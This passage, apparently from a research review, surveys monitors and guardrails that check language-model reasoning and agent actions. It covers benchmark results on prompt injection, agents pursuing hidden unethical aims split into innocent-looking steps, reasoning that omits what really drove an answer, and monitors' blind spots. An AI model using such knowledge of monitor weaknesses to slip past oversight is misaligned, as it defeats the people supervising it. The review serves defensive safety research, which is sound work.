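
Without the definitions in the prompt, accuracy at locating the first bad step fell from 92% to 59.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 89.7% to 73% for GPT-5.5. For the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it fell only from 90.3% to 88.8%.

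The 92% figure may be too high for ordinary mistakes. Attacks tend to produce obvious errors, such as a loop or a sudden change of subject. Most natural errors in the collection were logical fallacies or miscalculations. The monitor located 95% of the miscalculations but only 77% of the fallacies, which are hard to spot because each statement can look reasonable on its own.

The monitor rarely raised false alarms. It flagged 2.1% of the correct solutions in ProcessBench and 5.8% of those in BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of logic and arithmetic tasks. The process reward model flagged 3.6% in ProcessBench but 41.1% in BIG-Bench Mistake, possibly because it was trained on mathematics. These rates are per solution, and ProcessBench solutions are short, so the rate could be much higher for runs with hundreds of steps.

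On GSM8K, runs with the monitor took 14% less time on average than runs without it, probably because the monitor stopped some early. Under one attack, they took 4% longer. Another attack trapped the model in a loop for more than 428 seconds, but with the monitor the run ended in less than 4 seconds. The study reports total running time but not the delay between a bad step and the alarm, and it doesn't test whether the confidence values are calibrated.

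### Mistakes that a model and its evaluator share

An evaluator may accept a wrong step because it would have made the same mistake itself. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also tested SelfCheck, a method in which a model redoes each step and compares the result with the original. SelfCheck located the first bad step in only 33% of the faulty runs. They explain that the model often repeated the error, so the two versions agreed.

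DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on DeltaBench when judging its own reasoning than when judging that of similar models. GPT-4 also did poorly at judging its own Game of 24 expressions. These results suggest that models are worse at finding their own errors, but neither result is conclusive, because those errors might be harder for every evaluator to find. A fair test would compare these drops with how much unrelated evaluators' scores drop on the same texts.

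In the jury experiments, many of the errors missed by one copy of a model were caught by another copy of the same model. A jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 13 points higher than the best single copy, and a jury of three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B scored 11.8 points higher than its best single copy, though it still reached only 72.5. The solutions came from other models, so the experiments didn't test whether a jury would catch its own mistakes.

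In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) propose that an evaluator should count as independent only if it comes from a different model family than the generator. A new prompt or a different size of the same model isn't enough. They plan to give the same prompts and texts to evaluators that are identical to the generator, related to it, and unrelated to it. This comparison would directly measure the effect of shared errors, but the paper reports no results yet.

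Shared errors can also distort the tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that an evaluation becomes circular if the same family of judges supplies both the training reward and the final score. A model could learn to satisfy those judges without making fewer mistakes, and the test would not reveal the problem.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A monitor that reads reasoning can judge only what the model writes. Shukla and colleagues cite earlier findings that written explanations can omit parts of the prompt that influenced the answer, or justify an answer that the model had in effect already chosen. If a model uses an answer leaked in the prompt but writes out a valid derivation, the monitor would pass every step, even though the derivation didn't determine the answer.

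In the GPT-4 experiment, the model's verdicts didn't always match its stated calculations. GPT-4 calculated the value 24 for 81.6% of the 1,000 correct expressions but accepted only 79.1% of them, so it rejected at least 25 expressions after calculating the right value.

Right answers with wrong steps are weaker evidence that a model hid its real reasoning. The 51.8% figure for Omni-MATH includes solutions that only lack a necessary justification, an omission that need not affect the answer, so it does not measure how often the model hid its real reasoning.

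When outside influence leads to a wrong answer, the text often reveals it. In one attack that Wang, Zhou and colleagues studied, the prompt contains a plausible wrong answer. Annotators found that 67% of the resulting runs jumped to a conclusion and 24.5% contained a miscalculation. Without the monitor, the attack succeeded in 15% of attempts on one model and 18% on another; with it, none succeeded. This is a favourable case because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a gap or a false statement, while an argument for a leaked correct answer may contain neither.

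Some services return only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so an outside monitor can't check the individual steps. Wang, Zhou and colleagues limit their method to models whose reasoning is visible.

Researchers can test whether a written step influences the answer by changing the step and having the model finish from the edited text. Suppose a solution states that three tickets cost $12, then adds a $5 fee for a total of $17. An experimenter changes the $12 to $15 and predicts that the total will rise. If it stays at $17, the written price probably didn't determine it. Shukla and colleagues would record the prediction in advance, allow only one changed claim per edit, and withhold a score if fewer than two edits meet their rules. They regard the result as evidence of influence, not proof. Each edit needs at least one more call to the model, so the test is better suited to occasional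 audits than to checking every step of a run.

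## How well evaluators judge actions before they are carried out

An evaluator needs more information to judge actions than to judge reasoning, such as what the user has permitted and what an action would destroy. When it is part of a guardrail, it also has to judge each action without seeing the result.

### Inputs and labels

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write the job of an action evaluator as

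$$y_t = f(u, H_t, \mathcal{T}, a_t).$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $H_t$ is the history of earlier actions and their results, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tool descriptions, and $a_t$ is the action the agent proposes, together with its reasoning. The output $y_t$ is one of three labels: "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The software holds the action until it receives the label.

When an agent proposes to delete a folder called "old", an evaluator that rates the proposal has only the folder's name and whatever earlier steps revealed about its contents. If the agent never listed the files, nothing in the input may indicate that the deletion is dangerous. An evaluator that rates the completed step can find the owner's backups in the list of deleted files.

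*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) classifies actions as "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". An allowed action is an appropriate next step in the task. An unrelated action doesn't advance the task but creates no material risk. An unsafe action would have a serious side effect that the task doesn't require, such as destroying data, exposing it or changing the wrong file. An action that is both off-task and unsafe counts as unsafe. The labels don't indicate whether the task will succeed.

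A label gives the operator less control than a numeric score, because the operator has no threshold to adjust. With three labels, the operator can still decide whether the middle one blocks an action. Mou and colleagues count the middle label, "controversial", as unsafe in their main results.

### Dangerous surroundings and harmless actions

Mou and colleagues built TS-Bench from recorded runs on existing safety tests to test action evaluators. They labelled each tool call and noted whether the user's request was harmful and whether the call was linked to a *prompt injection*. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

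The TS-Bench test set has 7,188 steps from three sources. AgentHarm contains harmful requests from users. AgentDojo contains ordinary requests, but attackers inject instructions. ASB also includes injections, along with tools that are harmful in themselves. The study reports each evaluator's accuracy and the share of unsafe steps it caught. The false alarm rates below are calculated from these figures and the number of safe and unsafe steps.

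| Evaluator | AgentHarm: caught | False alarms | ASB: caught | False alarms | AgentDojo: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 78% | 60% | 29% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 18% | 15% | 8% | 22% | 4% |
| TS-Guard | 97% | 46% | 94% | 4% | 89% | 7% |

On AgentDojo, GPT-4o flagged all 352 unsafe steps but also about 540 of the 868 safe ones. Mou and colleagues explain that an injected instruction anywhere in the history can lead many evaluators to call the next action unsafe, even when the agent has ignored the instruction and is doing what the user asked. Such evaluators can detect a dangerous situation without being able to tell whether the agent is handling it well.

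Llama Guard 3, by contrast, flagged few of the unsafe steps that involved injections. Its developers built it to classify prompts and responses by their content, and a call that sends money to an attacker's account may contain no offensive or alarming words for it to detect.

TS-Guard, the team's own 7-billion-parameter evaluator, writes a short analysis and then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to an attack, and whether the action is safe. Its training reward is the fraction of these three judgments that are correct. Rewarding all three produced fewer false alarms than rewarding the safety label alone, presumably because the model had to learn to distinguish an attack in the history from an action that carries it out.

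Its results on ASB may overstate its performance, since the training data included other subject areas from the same collection. On AgentHarm, it still flagged 46% of the safe steps. Those false alarms matter less when the user's whole request is harmful, because little useful work is lost.

All these rates are for single steps, so the false alarm rate for whole runs would be higher.

Mou and colleagues also tested TS-Guard on complete tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. On AgentDojo without a guardrail, attacks succeeded 56% of the time and the agent completed 27% of the users' tasks. When TS-Guard ran inside a system that stops the run at an alarm, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and task completion fell to 21%. When TS-Guard's verdict was instead returned to the agent as feedback, attacks again succeeded about 1% of the time, and task completion rose to 43%.

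### Training on matched actions

If evaluators confuse a dangerous situation with a dangerous action, one remedy is to train them on examples that differ only in the action. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates such examples automatically. A language model plans a task in which one step will be the first unsafe one, and a simulator plays it out. The program then returns to the point just before that step and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it recognises the risk and finishes the task another way. A separate harmless run uses the same tools, so the evaluator can't learn to reject a tool by name.

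The labels therefore come from the plan rather than from people. A program checks the format of each run, and another language model checks whether the story is realistic and whether the unsafe step occurs where planned. This makes it practical to produce large amounts of data, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the generating model's mistakes and blind spots can carry over into the labels.

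They also found that evaluators tend to make far more errors of one kind than the other. In one comparison, an earlier agent guardrail, AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, caught 98.8% of unsafe cases but also flagged 73.5% of safe ones. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, caught 22.2% of unsafe cases and flagged 1.1% of safe ones. Each evaluator's verdicts were also less stable on the kind of case, safe or unsafe, that it judged less accurately.

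Since StepGuard returns a label, the team adjusts this balance during training. Let $\Delta$ be the evaluator's accuracy on safe examples minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, measured against a target gap. Apart from a correction for unequal numbers of examples, each example's influence on training is multiplied by

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 + \gamma \max(-\Delta, 0) & \text{for a safe example,} \\ 1 + \gamma \max(\Delta, 0) & \text{for an unsafe example.} \end{cases}$$

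With $\gamma = 2$, if the evaluator is 20 percentage points less accurate on safe examples than on unsafe ones, safe examples get a weight of 1.4 and unsafe ones a weight of 1. The weight on safe examples returns to 1 as the gap closes.

| Training of StepGuard | Unsafe cases caught | False alarms on safe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked examples | 91.1% | 30.7% |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 24.7% |
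| With balanced weights | 86.4% | 21.6% |

The balanced version lets slightly more attacks succeed, but agents complete more tasks. On AgentDojo, task completion was 90.7%, compared with 85.3% under ordinary reinforcement learning, and attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time instead of 0.9%. On AgentDyn, a related test, task completion rose from 60.0% to 66.7%, and the attack success rate was again 0.3 percentage points higher. Compared with having no guardrail, StepGuard reduced attack success on the two tests by 77% on average and lowered task completion by 2.8 percentage points.

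Useful work fell much more on AgentHarm. StepGuard reduced the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. No guardrail tested on AgentHarm combined strong protection with a small loss of useful work.

The training carries over to some unfamiliar sources of risk. A version trained on only two sources, malicious requests and injected instructions, judged completed runs involving six other sources with 74.9% accuracy. Training on all eight gave 76.8%, and the original model scored 49.6%.

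### Newer evaluators on the same steps

*AgentDoG2* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, adapts this method for an evaluator called AgentDoG-Step. Its main change is to require the evaluator to name the source of risk even when an action is safe. For example, the evaluator might learn to answer that an email contains an injected instruction but that the proposed action doesn't follow it. In a controlled comparison on AgentDojo steps, this requirement raised the F1 score for safe steps from 94.7 to 96.2 after the first stage of training, though the gap later shrank to half a point.

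The report scores each evaluator by the lower of two percentages: the share of unsafe steps it flags and the share of safe steps it passes. An evaluator that flags every step, or none, scores zero. A score of 90 means the evaluator flags at least 90% of unsafe steps and wrongly flags at most 10% of safe ones. StepShield is a third collection of labelled steps.

| Evaluator | AgentDojo | ASB | StepShield |
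|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Step, 4B | 95.9 | 87.9 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97.5 | 81.8 | 90.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.4 | 66.3 | 84.9 |
| StepGuard, 4B | 94.9 | 52.4 | 98.2 |

Current general models largely avoid the problem that GPT-4o had on AgentDojo. GPT-6.1 Sol catches at least 96% of the unsafe steps there and wrongly flags fewer than 4% of the safe ones.

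ASB remains harder. The other reported figures imply that GPT-6.1 Sol caught about 66% of the unsafe steps and flagged about 30% of the safe ones. StepGuard caught fewer of the unsafe steps, 52%, but flagged only about 2% of the safe ones. This version of ASB has 3,765 steps, close to the number in TS-Bench without its controversial steps, so the test apparently avoids borderline cases.

StepShield shows that when unsafe steps are rare, most of an evaluator's alarms can be false even if it passes most safe steps. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that only about 4% of all steps were unsafe. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 84.9% of the safe steps, but only about 22% of its alarms were right, compared with about 77% for AgentDoG-Step.

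In all three tests, annotators could use what happened after the action, while the evaluators had only the history and the proposed action. Some labels may therefore rest on facts that were unavailable to any guardrail before the action. The tests also use recorded steps, so they don't measure how many tasks a guarded agent would complete.

### Ordinary requests with hidden hazards

Most of these tests involve an attacker or a harmful request. In OSGuard, the user asks for something ordinary and nobody interferes, but the agent can still do damage in how it carries out the task. In one example, the user wants to clear YouTube entries from the browser history, to which Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan added other entries that should stay. Deleting the whole history would satisfy the request but also destroy data the user wanted to keep.

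The first part of the test has 324 proposed actions on a computer desktop. Human annotators labelled 80 as allowed, 116 as unrelated and 128 as unsafe. They used the same information as the evaluator (the original instruction, the current screen and the proposed action), so the labels don't depend on later events.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 79.9%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 60.2%. Gemini's precision and F1 scores imply that it labelled about 69% of the unsafe actions as unsafe and blocked about 4% of the actions it should have allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 48% of the unsafe actions as unsafe and blocked 30% of those it should have allowed. A guardrail would also stop an unsafe action that it mislabelled as unrelated, so the share of unsafe actions blocked could be higher than the share labelled unsafe.

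Gemini's lead may be partly an artefact of the test set, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview had itself proposed 217 of the 324 actions. Most of its advantage over GPT-5.1 came from a group of 112 of these proposals. Another 58 actions came from runs of tasks with hidden hazards like the one in the browser history. On those, Gemini was right 50% of the time and GPT-5.1 57% of the time. An evaluator that allowed every action would have scored 53%, because allowing was the correct answer for 31 of the 58.

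The second part of OSGuard tests whole tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan created 45 tasks from 40 existing ones that the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete. They left each instruction unchanged and added a hazard to the files, settings or accounts. A program then checked whether the agent had finished the task and whether everything that should have survived was intact.

| Outcome of 45 tasks | No guardrail | Gemini guardrail |
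|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed unsafely | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | 0 | 2 |

The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another. It also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. Although it judged single actions with almost 80% accuracy, it prevented only two of 17 unsafe outcomes. This effect is uncertain because there was only one run per condition and few outcomes changed.

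Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead the agent also mislead the guardrail. The guardrail also receives no history of earlier actions, which may add to the problem. If the agent opened a note two screens ago saying that a file must not change, the guardrail can't take that note into account.

### Harm that no single step shows

A history matters even more when every step looks reasonable on its own. Suppose someone on a university admissions committee publishes the selection criteria, revises their weights, and then discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each action is normal, but together they could be preparation for admitting candidates chosen in advance. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses cases like this to test whether a monitor can recognise what a run is leading to.

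The test has 1,000 short runs, arranged in pairs that start from the same task. One run in each pair pursues a hidden unethical aim. GPT-5-mini wrote the runs, and the team replaced phrases that gave the aim away, such as "presented as". The monitor receives only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must predict whether the run will end badly.

People scored an F1 of 0.907, but this figure is somewhat high because it comes from a sample of the runs and excludes annotators who did very poorly. Half the runs are bad, so an evaluator that flagged every run would score 0.667, and two of the smallest models scored almost the same. The last column of the table below gives the share of alarms that would be right if only 8% of runs were bad.

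| Evaluator | F1 | Bad runs missed | Alarms right at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.839 | 14% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, direct answer | 0.796 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.588 | 52% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62% | 90% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemma 3 have similar F1 scores but would make very different monitors. GPT-5.4 missed almost a third of the bad runs and almost never flagged a good one. Gemma 3 missed fewer, but about two thirds of its alarms would be false if 8% of runs were bad. That 8% is an estimate of how often users send malicious requests, which may be far from the rate at which agents misbehave.

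The Qwen3Guard guardrail models did worst, with F1 scores of 0.261 or less. They were trained to recognise openly harmful text, and these runs contain none before the cut-off.

Reasoning before answering made most of the Qwen3 models worse at this task, although it helped GPT-4 check finished solutions to the Game of 24. *PreAct-Bench* used GPT-5-mini to classify the mistakes in the reasoning behind missed cases. The most common were accepting a step because it followed an official procedure and judging each step separately without considering their combined effect. Checking a run step by step can therefore lead an evaluator to approve every step and miss the overall pattern.

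Scores rose as the monitor received more of the run, from the first 40% up to the last step before the open misconduct. An early alarm is therefore less reliable here, but it leaves more time to intervene.

Such an alarm is better evidence for taking a closer look than for blocking an action that may be legitimate. The same three steps on an admissions committee could be entirely honest, and people agreed only moderately on the labels. The scores also may not carry over to long runs by real agents, because a language model invented the runs and all of them were between five and ten steps long.

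### What the evaluator has to remember

*AgentDoG2* describes several ways in which harm can build up over a long run. An attacker can split a malicious plan into innocent-looking steps or hide an instruction in the agent's stored notes for use much later. An agent can rely on a permission that has expired, or treat an unverified claim in a summary as an approval. To catch these cases, an evaluator needs a record of:

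- the user's request, its limits and any later changes to them
- which permissions the agent has, who gave them and what they cover
- whether each instruction came from the user or from a file, a web page or stored notes
- what earlier actions changed
- any duties that are still open, such as revoking temporary access

The last item is a particular problem for a step evaluator. If an agent receives temporary access to a database and never gives it up, there is no proposed action to reject. The monitor has to check for unfinished duties at another time, such as when the agent proposes to end the task.

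Keeping the whole history in the input is the simplest solution, but the cost grows quickly. If each of $T$ steps adds $k$ tokens and the evaluator rereads everything before each action, it reads

$$k + 2k + \dots + Tk = \frac{k\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. The runs in ATBench-Pro, a test that accompanies *AgentDoG2*, average 49 tool calls and about 57,500 tokens. Rereading the growing history before each call would take about 1.4 million tokens, or 25 times the length of the run. Software can avoid some of this by storing the computation for text the evaluator has already processed.

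Longer histories can also reduce accuracy. *AgentDoG2* includes fast evaluators that judge completed runs. One had an F1 score of 77.9 and took 0.06 seconds per run on the older ATBench, whose runs average about 4,000 tokens. On ATBench-Pro, whose runs are longer, its score fell to 58.5 and its time rose to 1.46 seconds. A related model of the same size barely declined, from 70.9 to 68.9, so the loss isn't inevitable. The ATBench-Pro runs were also designed to contain risks that are harder to spot, so length alone may not explain the drop.

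Evaluating summaries would take less compute, but summaries can lose important details. If a summary includes "the transfer was approved" but omits that the approval came from an incoming email, an evaluator could mistake the attacker's claim for the user's permission.

### Steps, stages and whole runs

An evaluator can also get context without reading everything if it rates a unit larger than a single step. In *DynSTEER*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rate the *stages* between milestones. They argue that single steps are too small, because an ordinary retry or a harmless search can look like a failure out of context, and that a whole run is too large, because a final verdict doesn't show where the problem arose and comes too late to save any work.

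Before the agent starts, a language model uses the user's instruction and the list of tools to write several plans for the task. The program discards plans that break basic rules, such as those that use a tool that doesn't exist. It keeps the milestones that appear in most of the remaining plans, and the order in which some of them must happen. For example, an agent might have to find a contact's number before sending them a message, but it could find the number in more than one way.

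When the agent appears to reach a milestone, a point that every valid route must pass through, the evaluator reads everything since the previous milestone and scores that stage on qualities such as progress, efficiency, safety and recovery from errors. Simple programmed checks handle stages that are going well, and language models review weak or uncertain ones. The method required 7 to 21 evaluator calls per 100 agent steps, depending on the model and the test.

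Waiting for a milestone would be dangerous if the agent were about to delete something. DynSTEER therefore checks each proposed call immediately against a list of forbidden operations and uses stages only to judge the quality of the work. The monitor can stop a run for any of three reasons:

- the agent attempts a forbidden operation
- the quality of a stage falls too low
- the agent makes no progress towards the next milestone for 16 observations

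The language model also writes the list of forbidden operations. It included 75% of the operations on experts' lists, so a quarter of the dangerous calls would have passed this check.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on runs by four models. ToolSandbox has 509 tasks with simulated tools for messages, contacts and reminders. SWE-bench Pro contains software-engineering tasks, of which 39 remained after technical failures. Their main measure was how clearly the scores separated the four models. Rating stages instead of whole runs raised this measure from 0.027 to 0.050 on ToolSandbox and from 0.032 to 0.086 on SWE-bench Pro. The measure is useful for ranking models, but it isn't a detection rate, and a rating method can separate the models more clearly without being more accurate.

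Early stopping would have saved 17.7% of the agents' steps on ToolSandbox and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro. On ToolSandbox, it would have stopped between 17% and 27% of each model's runs. The team calculated these savings from recorded runs but did not count how many of the runs it would have stopped ended in success, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

At least one run succeeded that the stage evaluator would have stopped. An agent that had to set a reminder called the wrong tool with badly formatted inputs, retried several times and then found the right tool. The evaluation of the whole run gave it a perfect score, but the stage evaluator rated the second stage only 0.272. Shi and colleagues present the low rating as a strength, because it revealed clumsy work that the final result concealed. For a monitor meant to stop only hopeless runs, the rating would be a false alarm.

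Defining stages also requires knowing the milestones in advance. That is realistic for setting a reminder but much harder for open-ended research, where the agent may discover halfway through what the task requires.

### Decisions that a person should check

Some actions are neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe, because the right choice depends on what the user wants. An agent that analyses survey data might drop all incomplete records, which is reasonable for some purposes and misleading for others. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether monitors can find such decisions in long runs and point to the evidence. The test, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each.

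The part most relevant to runtime monitoring uses real conversations between programmers and coding agents. The team found places where the user objected to something the agent had done, and removed the objection and everything after it. The monitor must identify the decision the user objected to and cite one or two passages as evidence. Human reviewers checked that the evidence was available before the user objected.

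When monitors read the original record, they cited at least one reference passage in 34 to 55% of the conversations, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55%. The prompt told the monitors there was a decision to find. A live monitor would have no such hint and would first have to decide whether anything needed attention.

The other two parts examine finished software. In one, the team removed requirements from the task description, and the monitor has to identify which of the program's behaviours the description no longer covers. In the other, the team made five changes to a program's behaviour that the existing tests didn't catch, so a monitor that relied on test results would have missed them all. One change, for example, was to count an answer as correct if its meaning was similar instead of requiring an exact match.

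The monitor again did worse on longer conversations. Averaged over three models, it cited a correct passage in 67% of the shortest third of conversations and 42% of the longest third. Sun and colleagues therefore reorganise the record before the monitor reads it. A program without a language model groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, sorts these groups by task and marks the links between tasks. The monitor still receives the original text of each passage. This raised the average for the longest third from 42% to about 53%.

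The team also connected the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as an experimental add-on. In five research tasks based on known problems, Codex told the user about the key issue only when it had the add-on. In one task, samples derived from the validation data had entered the training data, causing an apparent improvement. The add-on traced the samples to their source, and the agent reported the leak and kept the earlier version. Because the team chose tasks that each contained a problem, the results don't show how often the add-on would interrupt sound work.

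## What to do when the monitor raises an alarm

The operator's software can respond to an alarm in six main ways, and the choice among them can matter as much as the alarm's accuracy.

| Response | Benefit if the alarm is true | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Saves computation and prevents later actions | Loses a good result |
| Decline to answer | Keeps a wrong answer from the user | Withholds a right answer |
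| Send feedback and let the model try again | May repair the run | Uses tokens and may derail a sound plan |
| Return to an earlier state | Removes the bad step | Discards good work, and the second try may go worse |
| Call a stronger evaluator | Confirms the problem before anyone acts | Adds a model call and a delay |
| Ask a person | Brings in knowledge the evaluator lacks | Takes the person's time and holds up the agent |

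Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. If a monitor halts an agent while it is moving a folder, someone has to work out which files have moved.

### Recovered and disrupted runs

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when software acts on every alarm. A small critic model rated each step of an agent's run. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the software either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning to the agent's context. The team also ran the same tasks without the critic.

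Let $p$ be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$.

The disruption rate $d$ depends on how often false alarms occur and how badly they disrupt the agent. The severity of the disruption varied greatly between models. With a critic that had an AUROC of 0.94, undoing actions on HotpotQA cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% but left GLM-4.7's at about 70%. The harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After the intervention, it often abandoned that answer and began an unnecessary search.

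The critic's interventions lowered Qwen-3-8B's accuracy almost as much as random ones did. The model answered 57% of the questions correctly on its own, 51% with the critic, and 49% when the software intervened at random equally often. A perfect critic that intervened only in runs bound to fail would have raised accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points across the three models. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points.

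Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$ before deployment. They tested this on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of its tasks. The pilot gave $r = 12\%$ and $d = 56\%$, so intervention should help if more than 82% of tasks fail. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. But only about five in 50 tasks succeeded without intervention, so a 50-task pilot gives a rough estimate of $d$.

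### The break-even false alarm rate

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) worked out how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. They studied simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. After an alarm, the operator stops the robot, resets the scene and starts a new attempt.

The unit of cost is one reset. Each robot step costs $c$, set so that a typical successful run costs 0.1 resets. $C$ is the average cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor, including any failed attempts.

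Without an alarm, a failed run continues until it times out at step $T_f$ and then needs a reset. Stopping the run after an alarm at step $t_d$ still requires the reset, so it saves only the remaining time, $c\,(T_f - t_d)$.

After a false alarm at step $t_{fa}$, the operator resets once and runs a whole new task, which adds $1 + C$. The operator also skips the rest of the interrupted run, which would have succeeded at step $T_s$. The net cost is $1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})$.

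If a share $p$ of runs fail, the monitor detects a share $D$ of them, and its false alarm rate is $f$, savings and costs balance when

$$p\,D\,c\,(T_f - t_d) = (1-p)\,f\,\big[1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})\big].$$

Solving for $f$ gives the break-even false alarm rate:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{D\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_{fa})}.$$

One monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for some time. It caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Its false alarm rate was 7.25%, although the team had chosen the threshold to give 5%. The break-even rate was 1.01%. The published figures imply the following totals for 1,000 attempts, of which 137 fail.

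| Event | Number | Effect of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure caught | 121 | Saves 0.09 resets | 11 resets saved |
| False alarm | 63 | Costs 1.24 resets | 78 resets lost |

One false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would yield a net saving only if its false alarm rate stayed below 2.0 to 3.3%, depending on the robot model and when the false alarms occur.

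When an alarm triggered a short scripted recovery movement instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, no monitor was clearly better than having none on the two main sets of tasks. A monitor did save money in some tests with a deliberately weakened robot, including one where 34% of runs failed.

### From robots to language-model agents

The method also applies to language-model agents, but the 1% figure depends on assumptions that often don't hold for them. In *RESCUE*, the penalty for a reset equals the value of ten successful runs, but restarting a coding agent in a fresh copy of its files carries almost no penalty. If resets had no penalty and all else were equal, the formula would give a break-even rate of about 15%, and the monitor with 7.25% false alarms would be worth using.

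The formula also assumes that a new attempt has an average chance of success. This is too optimistic when an agent retries the same task, because the tasks that trigger alarms tend to be hard.

Robot failures in these tests were also impossible to miss, since every one ended in a timeout. A language model can finish with a wrong answer that nobody notices, or delete something on the way. Catching such a run is worth much more than the remaining computation. If a correct alarm is worth $B$ and a false one costs $L$, the break-even rate becomes

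$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot D\cdot\frac{B}{L}.$$

Suppose 1% of runs would do damage and the monitor detects 90% of them. If preventing the damage does as much good as a false alarm does harm, the operator can tolerate a false alarm rate of up to 0.9%. If it does ten times as much good, the limit is 9%.

### Stopping and restarting

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested stopping and restarting on agents that fix problems in software projects. Their monitor, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the problem description and the last eight steps. With a 5% limit on false alarms, stopping flagged runs saved 14.6 to 20.4% of the tokens across four agents. For Qwen3.6-27B, token use fell by 20.4% and the success rate by about 3 percentage points, a better trade-off than e-valuator's on competition mathematics. A rule based only on step count saved 11.4% of the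 tokens. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites another early-stopping method as cutting execution steps by 13 to 26%.

The team raised the limit to 25% so that more failing runs would be restarted. The monitor then stopped about 39 of every 100 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, including 16 that would have succeeded. The table is calculated from the reported rates.

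| Response, per 100 tasks | Successes lost | Failures rescued | Change in success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from nothing | 4.4 | 4.6 | +0.2 points | 18% |
| Restart with saved edits | 1.4 | 6.6 | +5.2 points | 44% |

In the second version, the new run receives the old run's code changes but none of its conversation. The changes come as a patch, switched off at first, which the agent can inspect, apply or ignore. Wang and colleagues avoided written summaries because these tended to bias the new run toward the old run's mistaken reasoning. The patch helped most with false alarms because it preserved the good work in those runs.

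Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, offer one reason why restarting from scratch achieves so little. A run can fail because the problem is hard, the model is weak, or the attempt went badly, and retrying is a good response only in the last case. If the model is weak, it makes more sense to switch to a stronger one, and if the problem defeats most models, to stop or ask a person.

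The failure predictors, which read the first part of a run, had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score based only on how often other models failed the same problem reached 0.92. The predictors added nothing measurable to knowing the problem's difficulty and which model was running. Alarms of this kind therefore flag hard problems and weak models, where a retry is least likely to work.

Retrying could still help. In a separate collection where two older models attempted each problem several times, differences between attempts accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes. An evaluator that could recognise bad attempts would therefore be valuable. Shi and Assunção's results don't rule one out, because they tested fairly simple text classifiers.

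### Declining to answer

Withholding answers reduces the number of wrong ones that reach users, even if the monitor chooses which ones to withhold at random. If a share $w$ of answers are wrong and the monitor withholds a random share $a$, users receive wrong answers on $w(1-a)$ of the tasks. A fair test therefore compares the monitor with one that withholds the same share of answers at random.

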